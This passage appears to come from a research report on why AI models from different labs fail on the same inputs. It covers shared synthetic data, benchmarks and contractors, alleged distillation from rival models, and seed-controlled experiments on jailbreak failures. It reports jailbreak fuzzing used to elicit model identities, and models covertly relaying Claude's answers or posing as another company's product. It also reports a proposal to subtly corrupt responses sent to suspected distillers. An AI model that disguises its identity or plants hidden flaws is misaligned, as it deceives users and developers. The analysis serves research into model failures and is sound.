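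Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from its own Kimi K3 by converting 24 of K3's attention layers to DeepSeek's sparse attention and training the model further. A researcher could measure whether K3.1 Pro's errors are closer than K3's to those of DeepSeek's models, and whether this shift is larger than any shift toward models without sparse attention. The further training would complicate the result because it changed more than the attention layers.

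## Shared synthetic data, benchmarks and contractors

Labs with no staff or designs in common can still train on the same synthetic data, test on the same benchmarks and hire the same contractors. Technical reports and news coverage document many cases of this sharing. There is much less evidence that it makes models fail on the same inputs.

### How models write training data

One common way to make synthetic data for pretraining is to have a model rewrite web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two typical instructions. One asks for clear, well-organized prose like Wikipedia's, and the other asks for a question-and-answer conversation about the page. The output depends on the instruction, the rewriting model and the pages chosen. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests these choices separately and uses the best combination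 to create FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

Models can also write training questions. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia describes how it extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models turn each into a question. Adding these questions late in the training of a smaller model raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 40% to 50%.

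Models write some of the data used in post-training, including reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that comes before a final answer. *Olmo 3* took many of its prompts from open collections, including OpenThoughts3. Where a reasoning trace in that collection was incomplete, *Olmo 3* used Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the model that had written the originals, to generate a full one. It also removed responses in which the model identified itself as something other than Olmo. That filter removes an obvious sign of the other model, but a plausible mistake in the reasoning could pass.

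When a model rewrites web pages as training data, it can correct a false claim or repeat it in several forms. If a page contains the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a good model might fix the error. Otherwise, it could produce an article and a set of questions that both repeat the myth. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned knowledge more reliably when the training text expressed it in varied forms, and suggests that this is one reason Nvidia's rewritten web text works well. Varied wording would presumably help a model learn a falsehood too.

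### Datasets that several labs use

Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets are the clearest case of shared training data. The South Korean company Motif Technologies reports in *Motif 3* (2026) that about 70% of its model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens came from these datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) lists every data source for the Soofi S model. By its figures, Nvidia's datasets make up about 19 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens in the mix for the first training phase. Another Korean report, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), cites Nemotron web and code datasets.

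Soofi S shares so much training text with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano that any matching errors could easily come from the data rather than from their common architecture.

Not all of this text is synthetic. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one release of 2.5 trillion English tokens that combines ordinary web pages with rewritten and translated ones. In Nemotron 3 Ultra's training mix, filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase and 38% in the second. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee. If all of them went into Trinity Large's 20-trillion-token mix, they would make up about 40% of it. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a family of small models trained only on synthetic text, which its makers built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Soofi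 S uses the German part of that dataset.

A public dataset written with one company's model can pass that model's mistakes to other labs. A lab that trains on its own model's text may reinforce the model's mistakes, but it doesn't spread them to other labs. Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases for its legal dataset. Both Nvidia and Motif trained on that dataset, so if Qwen3 misstated who won a case, both companies' models may have learned the same error. Motif filtered some of Nvidia's data, which could have removed some of these mistakes. Alibaba publishes Qwen3's weights, so this differs from training on a closed rival's outputs without permission.

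In Nvidia's tests, adding the legal data to the training of a smaller model raised its average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6% to 74.7%. These scores don't show whether models from different labs now make the same legal mistakes.

The leading closed labs also use synthetic data, but there is little evidence that they share it with each other. *BeyondWeb* (2025) cites Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI as users of large rewritten corpora and notes that OpenAI highlighted its use of synthetic data in developing GPT-5. If each company generated the text with its own model, they have only the method in common.

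### How a shared benchmark selects for the same gaps

During development, a lab tries many changes to its training and keeps those that raise its benchmark scores. If labs use the same benchmarks, their models can therefore keep the same faults that those benchmarks don't test for, even if the labs share no data.

Suppose two labs use one mathematics test in which every problem can be solved. It doesn't check whether a model notices that a problem leaves out a necessary fact. Each lab starts with a model that errs on 40% of solvable problems and 40% of problems with a missing fact. On each kind of problem, the two models' errors are independent. Both labs try two changes:

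- Training on worked solutions reduces errors on solvable problems to 10%. But the model also learns to answer every problem, so its errors on problems with a missing fact rise to 50%.
- Training on examples that ask for the missing fact reduces errors on those problems to 10% and has no effect on solvable ones.

The first change raises the test score by 30 points and the second doesn't affect it, so both labs keep only the first. The table shows the result if users ask both kinds of problem equally often. In the last column, lab B instead uses a test made up of problems with missing facts, so it keeps only the second change.

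| | Before | Both labs use the same test | Lab B uses the other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's error rate | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Lab B's error rate | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 13% | 4.5% |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 16% | 9% | 7.5% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 |

When two labs use the same test, both models improve but their errors become correlated. If the labs use different tests, the models fail in different places, as in Littlewood and Miller's theory, and they fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. The shared gap counts as inheritance because it comes from a common method and shrinks when one lab replaces the test.

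Benchmarks also affect which data labs choose. According to *Physics of Language Models*, Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on several corpora and compared their average scores on ten tests. The model trained on the best part of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. Any lab that chose a corpus by this average would pick Nemotron-CC, which may help explain why so many developers use it.

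Some developers create training data that imitates the benchmarks. Nvidia generated synthetic questions modeled on the practice questions that come with many public benchmarks, without using the questions that count toward the score. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that this raised accuracy from 30.8% to 41.9% on GPQA, but only from 64.8% to 66.6% on MMLU-Pro. The larger gain could come from better scientific reasoning or from familiarity with the format. Droste and colleagues trained Soofi S on paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, and point to similar data in Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

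### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking that many developers follow. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

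A company that tests several versions of a model and releases the highest scorer tends to get an inflated score, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Some of the team worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that the difference between the two copies was within normal statistical error, that any developer could test several versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The two sides disagree most about the size of the inflation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation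 relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, criticized LMArena's first replies on social media for ignoring the incentive to test many versions and publish only the best. LMArena's longer response addresses this incentive and argues that helping developers identify their best models is good. The size of the inflation affects how fair the ranking is, but it matters less for shared weaknesses than the fact that several labs use votes from the same website to choose between versions.

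Those votes may reward style over accuracy. Surge AI reviewed 500 of them and disagreed with 52%, arguing that voters prefer responses that look impressive to ones that are correct. Surge sells human ratings, so it has an interest in criticizing free ones. But at least one company has clearly tailored a model to voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

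Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on Arena data. They kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't establish an equal gain on the Arena itself. The experiment also didn't test whether two labs that train this way would be left with the same errors.

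### Faulty tests and memorized solutions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model writes code to fix a problem, and the code has to pass tests that the model can't see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% of the reviewed tasks required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. In one task, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", although the description never gave that name. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the task description didn't mention.

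The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were difficult for o3, but it still means that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved. Many of the failures that different labs' models shared on this benchmark may therefore have come from bad tests rather than weaknesses in the models.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had trained on the tasks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the exact change to a rule for checking usernames. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest examples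 for them.

This is more direct evidence of shared training text than the companies' public summaries provide. The models had probably been trained on the same public code, since the tasks come from repositories that many developers use for training. Memorization can also help a model pass a faulty test, because the official solution may contain the unstated detail that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Labs that compete on such a benchmark could therefore favor models that have memorized the same solutions.

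OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too weak, so code that did only part of the job could pass. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Several labs could all reward incomplete work if they select models with tests like these, though the audit didn't measure that effect.

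### Contractors with several customers

Labs pay outside companies for human ratings, expert-written tasks and training environments. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project, in which an agent attempts tasks and a program grades the results. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best-known suppliers of training data.

A security breach at Mercor in 2026 provided good evidence that rival labs use the same supplier of training data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce this data, and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used. The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's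 *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated. The breach also affected Mercor's contractors, and at least seven class actions followed, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

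The breach shows that one supplier's security failure can affect several labs at once. The reports describe exposed data rather than altered data, so the breach isn't evidence that the labs' models acquired a common weakness. An attacker who changed a supplier's tasks might be able to cause such a weakness, but only if several labs trained on the changed tasks.

Contractors could also spread mistakes without selling the same data to two labs. Suppose Mercor hired the same doctors to write separate medical tasks for two labs, and the doctors all followed outdated advice about a drug. Both labs would reward their models for giving the outdated answer. If the advice were widespread in the profession, separate groups of doctors could produce the same result, and changing suppliers wouldn't help.

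A single supplier can select and prepare all of a model's pretraining data, as DatologyAI did for Arcee's three Trinity models. If DatologyAI used the same filters and rewriting methods for another lab, both labs' models could inherit the same gaps.

Suppliers of training data can also test models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) names Scale AI as an evaluator that runs its own leaderboard and keeps some or all of its testing process private. Scale also sells training data, so a customer might receive practice tasks that resemble Scale's tests, even if nobody intended it. Several customers' models could then improve on the same tasks while keeping the same untested faults.

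These effects are plausible, but there is no public evidence that a contractor's mistake has caused models from different labs to fail on the same inputs. To look for such a case, a researcher would need to know which tasks each lab bought and who wrote them, and labs usually treat that information as a trade secret.

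## Accusations that companies trained on rivals' models

A company can also collect training text directly from a rival's model, rather than through a contractor or public dataset. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale without permission. They have published much more about how many requests the companies sent than about how the resulting models changed.

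### The accusations

DeepSeek was the first company accused of training on a rival's models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites an accusation by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy website.

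Anthropic published its first accusation the same month. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

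In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese labs, including four that the earlier report had not named. The figures in the table are lower limits.

| Lab | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
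| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The counts can't be used to rank the labs because they cover such different periods. In June, Anthropic had also attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, dates those exchanges between April 22 and June 5, so some of them are probably also included in the 151 million.

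The US government made its own accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot on September 30 of distilling its models on a wide scale.

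These accusations all concern Chinese labs' use of American models, so they don't explain the errors that Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models share with each other.

### Replies from China and the companies

The Chinese embassy called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply on September 9, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson called the advisory's allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

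In July, the same ministry had said that many American AI companies used Chinese models for distillation. Chen and Li don't name any of those companies. If the ministry is right, errors could pass between American and Chinese models in both directions.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

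Kratsios said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied in July that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, more than five weeks before K3. Five weeks is probably too short to pretrain a model of K3's size on Fable's outputs, though it could be long enough to use some of them in post-training.

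Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters on July 21 that K3's gains came from its new architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also pointed to a lack of evidence.

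These replies answer the charge that K3 is essentially a copy. A model with a new architecture could still have been trained partly on Claude's responses, and even a small amount of that data could pass on a particular mistake.

### Problems with the US advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. To support this claim, they would need to know how much less capable each model would be without the rival's outputs, which a count of requests doesn't measure.

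The dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February 2025, a month after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as V3.2. In that case, the distillation must have continued after mid-2025, and most of the list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek built the original R1.

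According to the advisory, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic, which runs Fable and is best placed to confirm this, reports that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable that it describes to Zhipu. Anthropic's account therefore doesn't support the claim about K3, but it doesn't directly contradict it either, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and the agencies may have information from other sources.

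Moonshot's list of sources also includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so listing its outputs isn't evidence that Moonshot extracted anything from a closed model.

None of these problems shows that the campaigns didn't happen. Five of the advisory's six companies also appear in Anthropic's reports. But Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It supports limits on chip exports to China and argues in the February report that distillation strengthens the case for them.

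In their advisory, the agencies urge American companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. If Anthropic altered its answers in the same way for several labs and they all trained on those answers, their models could acquire the same flaw. That flaw would be much better evidence of inheritance than a count of exchanges, because the company that planted it would know where it came from.

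### What exchange counts leave out

Not every exchange with Claude becomes a training example. Labs can discard responses or use them in other ways. Anthropic says that most of the roughly 3 million exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up reasoning text that Zhipu had already collected. It says Zhipu also used Claude to grade its own models' outputs and filter training data, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments.

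Training on a rival model's answers can pass on different weaknesses than using the rival as a grader. A student model trained on Claude's worked solutions may repeat Claude's algebra mistakes. If Claude only grades the student's own solutions, the student isn't trained on Claude's algebra, but it is rewarded for any mistake Claude overlooks. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

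The amount of text is also uncertain. If every response had 1,000 tokens and the labs kept them all, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield 151 billion tokens, and the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would yield 150 million. Those totals are 1.2% and 0.001% of a 12.5-trillion-token pretraining corpus, the size of Motif 3's, but they could be a large share of a much smaller post-training dataset. Anthropic says distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

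Benchmark scores also can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering, as SCSP acknowledges. It reports that on an index combining more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap therefore grew during part of the period in which the campaigns allegedly took place.

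Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's responses as their own. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot over ten days. A researcher who compared Kimi with Claude through Moonshot's service during that time might have compared Claude with itself, and mistaken the result for evidence that two separate models fail alike. Testing Kimi's published weights directly avoids this problem.

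### One teacher for several labs

If Anthropic's account is right, at least seven labs have used Claude as a source of training data. Their models could then resemble one another even if the labs shared nothing directly. Suppose Claude gets 4% of questions wrong. Two models trained on its outputs each get a random half of those questions wrong by copying Claude's mistakes, and each errs independently on 8% of the questions Claude gets right. Each model is then wrong on 9.7% of all questions, and both are wrong on 1.6%. If all their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.9%.

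Anthropic could test for this effect because its records of the exchanges include some of the prompts that each lab collected and the mistakes in Claude's responses. It could check whether a lab's next model repeats those mistakes more often than an equally accurate model from a lab that didn't use Claude, then repeat the comparison with similar prompts that the first lab hadn't sent. Neither of Anthropic's two reports includes such a test.

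### Models that name another company as their maker

Without access to such records, outside researchers have to look for evidence in the models themselves. For example, another company's model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT or Claude. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for this, starting with 50 prompts containing questions such as which company had developed the model. A program called GPTFuzz repeatedly rewrote the prompts as jailbreaks, designed to get around a model's training, and another model compared each answer with the facts.

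The answers were scored in three ways. The loose score counts any contradiction about the model's identity. The strict score counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known model or company's product. The hard score also requires that the name appear in the answer but not in the prompt, so that the prompt can't have suggested it. DeepSeek-V3 had a loose score of 0.34, a strict score of 0.25 and a hard score of 0.07, so much of the apparent evidence doesn't count under the hard score.

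GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao-Pro gave almost none. All of these are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't test the accusations about newer models.

The test can miss distillation. Phi-4, a Microsoft model that Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT models, did not get the highest score. Most of its answers named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, probably because Microsoft had carefully prepared the training data about the model's identity. A lab can also remove the rival's name from the data before training, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory that MiniMax tried to make Anthropic's Claude Code act as a MiniMax product. A student model trained on such responses would name MiniMax as its developer.

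The test can also falsely suggest distillation. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a strict score of 0.29, higher than Qwen-Max's 0.25. Post-training reduced Llama's score to 0.08 and that of the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 from 0.21 to zero. Lee and colleagues interpret the higher scores of base models as evidence of more distillation, but a base model has had little or no training in what to call itself, so it uses names that were common in its pretraining text.

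### Similarities in writing style

A model's writing can also serve as a statistical fingerprint, because models differ in how often they use particular phrases, headings and ways of ordering an argument. If a student model's patterns match those of one possible teacher unusually well, that suggests the student trained on the teacher's text.

Lee and colleagues compared responses from eleven models with those of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompts came from ArenaHard, Numina (mathematics problems) and ShareGPT (conversations). A language model rated each pair of responses from 1 to 5 for similarity in style, logical structure and content. As a simpler check, the researchers measured how many two-word sequences the responses shared.

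| Model | Developer | Average similarity | Mathematics only | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | OpenAI | 4.24 | 4.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 4.17 | 4.34 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 4.14 | 4.40 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 4.10 | 4.13 | 0.22 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 4.05 | 4.40 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | 4.05 | 4.13 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.24 |
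| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 3.88 | 4.31 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.74 | 4.11 | 0.19 |
| Doubao-Pro | ByteDance | 3.72 | 4.13 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 3.63 | 3.73 | 0.21 |

Lee and colleagues concluded from this ranking and the identity test that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions.

However, the ranking depends heavily on the measure. DeepSeek-V3 is well above Doubao in average similarity but level with it in shared word pairs. On the mathematics problems, Phi-4 and both Qwen models resembled the August version of GPT-4o more than the May version of GPT-4o did. Solutions to the same problem tend to follow the same steps in the same order, so a high score on these problems may mean only that both models used the usual method.

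Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on data from the evaluation itself to check that the similarity score responds to distillation. The model's score on ArenaHard rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. This shows that training on a teacher's text makes a student more similar to the teacher, but a model with a high score may not have had that teacher.

### How web text can produce the same signs

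A model can learn to say that OpenAI made it even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request. People post chatbot conversations on forums, in blogs and in public datasets, and crawlers collect them. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 conversations in which someone asks a chatbot who made it, and the answer is OpenAI in 900 of them. Pretraining adjusts the base model to predict this text accurately, so it learns to give "OpenAI" a probability of about 0.9 after that question. Post-training teaches it the name of its actual developer, but an unusual prompt may still bring out the older answer.

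Writing style can spread in the same way. If a corpus contains many ChatGPT answers with a short introduction, a numbered list and a closing offer of help, a base model trained on it learns to answer questions in that format. Post-training datasets that another organization built with ChatGPT would have a stronger effect. A lab that uses them might not know which model wrote them.

When a model names a rival, that is evidence of distillation only to the extent that distilled models do it more often than others. Suppose half of a group of models trained directly on a rival's outputs. If 60% of those models name the rival, and web text leads 40% of the rest to name it too, then a model that names the rival has a 60% chance of having trained on its outputs, only 10 percentage points above the starting 50%. If only 2% of the rest named the rival, the chance would be 97%.

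Qwen-Max referred to Claude in 32% of the answers that counted toward its strict score, whereas the openly available Qwen2.5 models mainly referred to GPT. Qwen-Max also tended to refuse to play a role before calling itself Claude, in wording very similar to Claude's own. Ordinary web text would probably have led a model to call itself ChatGPT, which was much more widely used at the time. Claude's outputs are therefore a likely source of this behavior, but Alibaba could have obtained them from a public dataset instead of collecting them itself.

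The difference between deliberate distillation and training on web text matters a great deal for the accusations but less for shared weaknesses. If a Chinese model learned one of ChatGPT's mistakes from a forum, it has the same mistake it would have if its developers had asked ChatGPT directly. The remedies differ, because a lab can stop sending requests to a rival's model much more easily than it can remove that model's text from a web crawl.

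### Whether safeguards are copied too

Anthropic argues that distillation copies a model's abilities without its protections. In February, it wrote that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain its safeguards, and by September it said that the safeguards do not transfer. It also says that in its own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges collected to train it contained little about those subjects.

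A plausible reason for the difference is that a lab that wants coding skill collects successful coding sessions, which rarely include a refusal. The student model therefore gets thousands of examples of writing a program and few or none of declining a request. Filters that run outside the teacher model don't appear in the training text at all.

Some habits of refusal may still be copied. Lee and colleagues interpreted Qwen-Max's refusals to role-play as a sign that it had absorbed Claude's safety training. But a model can learn the wording of a refusal without reliably refusing dangerous requests.

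If Anthropic is right, a student model could share its teacher's mistakes in mathematics but not its resistance to harmful requests. A jailbreak that works on the student might then fail on the teacher. Distillation could therefore make two models more alike on some inputs and less alike on others. Anthropic has not published the experiments behind its claim, but other researchers have trained one model on another's outputs under controlled conditions and measured what the student learned.

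## Experiments that vary training data, random seeds and architecture

Several teams have trained groups of models that differ in only one respect, either training data, random seed or architecture, and compared where the models fail. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but the researchers know exactly what the models in each group have in common.

### Early tests of shared data and shared base models

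Bommasani and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis in 2022, partly on records about people, such as 1,000 German credit contracts and a large US census survey. They trained several simple models to make different predictions about each person, such as whether the person had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all the models trained on the same sample of people. In the other, each trained on a separate sample of the same size from the same source.

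Sharing a sample usually made the models fail the same people more often, although in some settings it made no difference or had the opposite effect. Each model's error rate was almost the same whether or not the models shared a sample, because the sample's size and source did not change. The effect shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one source contain nearly the same information. If two labs' corpora resemble large samples from the same web, collecting different pages may do little to make their models' errors differ.

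Bommasani and colleagues also tested shared base models, with mixed results. They built models that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a general image model, and others were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. The models trained from scratch failed on the same people most often, although the team had expected the models built on CLIP to do so. The models trained from scratch may have learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the others from learning them. If so, a shared base model can make systems less alike by weakening the influence of their shared training data.

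In a second set of tests, the team adapted the language model RoBERTa to four text-classification tasks. As the hypothesis predicts, outcomes were most uniform when the adaptation left all of RoBERTa's weights unchanged. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced outcomes about as uniform as one that adjusted all of them. So the share of weights two systems have in common is a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

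### Twin language models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether two language models with the same training data fail on the same inputs. They used DataDecide, a public collection of base models that covers 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in their random seed. Each model has a billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

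Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts that a safe model should refuse. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the fraction of its 20 responses in which it failed to refuse. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' failure rates across the prompts.

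Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not have a measured correlation of 1. To remove this noise, the team used a standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

A model's reliability is the expected correlation between its failure rates and those from a fresh set of its own responses. If both models have a reliability of 0.95 and the observed correlation between their failure rates is 0.90, the corrected correlation is about 0.95.

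The table shows the corrected averages. The main recipe is DCLM, which the team studied in more detail than the others.

| What the two models share | All 25 recipes | Main recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The same recipe and seed, but separate runs | – | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, with different seeds | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither recipe nor run | 0.779 | – |

Two models from the same pretraining run share everything up to the end of pretraining. Comparing them with pairs that share only a recipe isolates the effect of the run. Sharing a run raises the correlation in which prompts the models fail to refuse by 0.173, which is 5.4 times the 0.032 increase from sharing a recipe.

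Twins were more alike than other pairs in all 25 recipes. On the main recipe, the difference was 0.171 for models with a billion weights, 0.211 for models with 300 million and 0.204 for models with 150 million. Replacing the safety examples in post-training with examples from other public datasets also hardly changed the difference.

### Running the same seed again

Twins also share a pretraining seed, and therefore the same starting weights and data order. To test whether the seed explains their similarity, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Models from these separate runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for models with different seeds and well below the 0.985 for twins.

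Runs with the same seed can diverge because computer chips don't always add numbers in the same order. A different order changes how the results are rounded, and these tiny differences can grow over a long training run.

The team also trained models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order with another run. Both kinds of pair had a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither, so neither factor had a detectable effect on its own. Twins are alike because they share the particular base model that one run happened to produce. Two labs that used the same corpus, code and seed would probably still get models that differ in which prompts they fail on.

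### How often models fail, and on what

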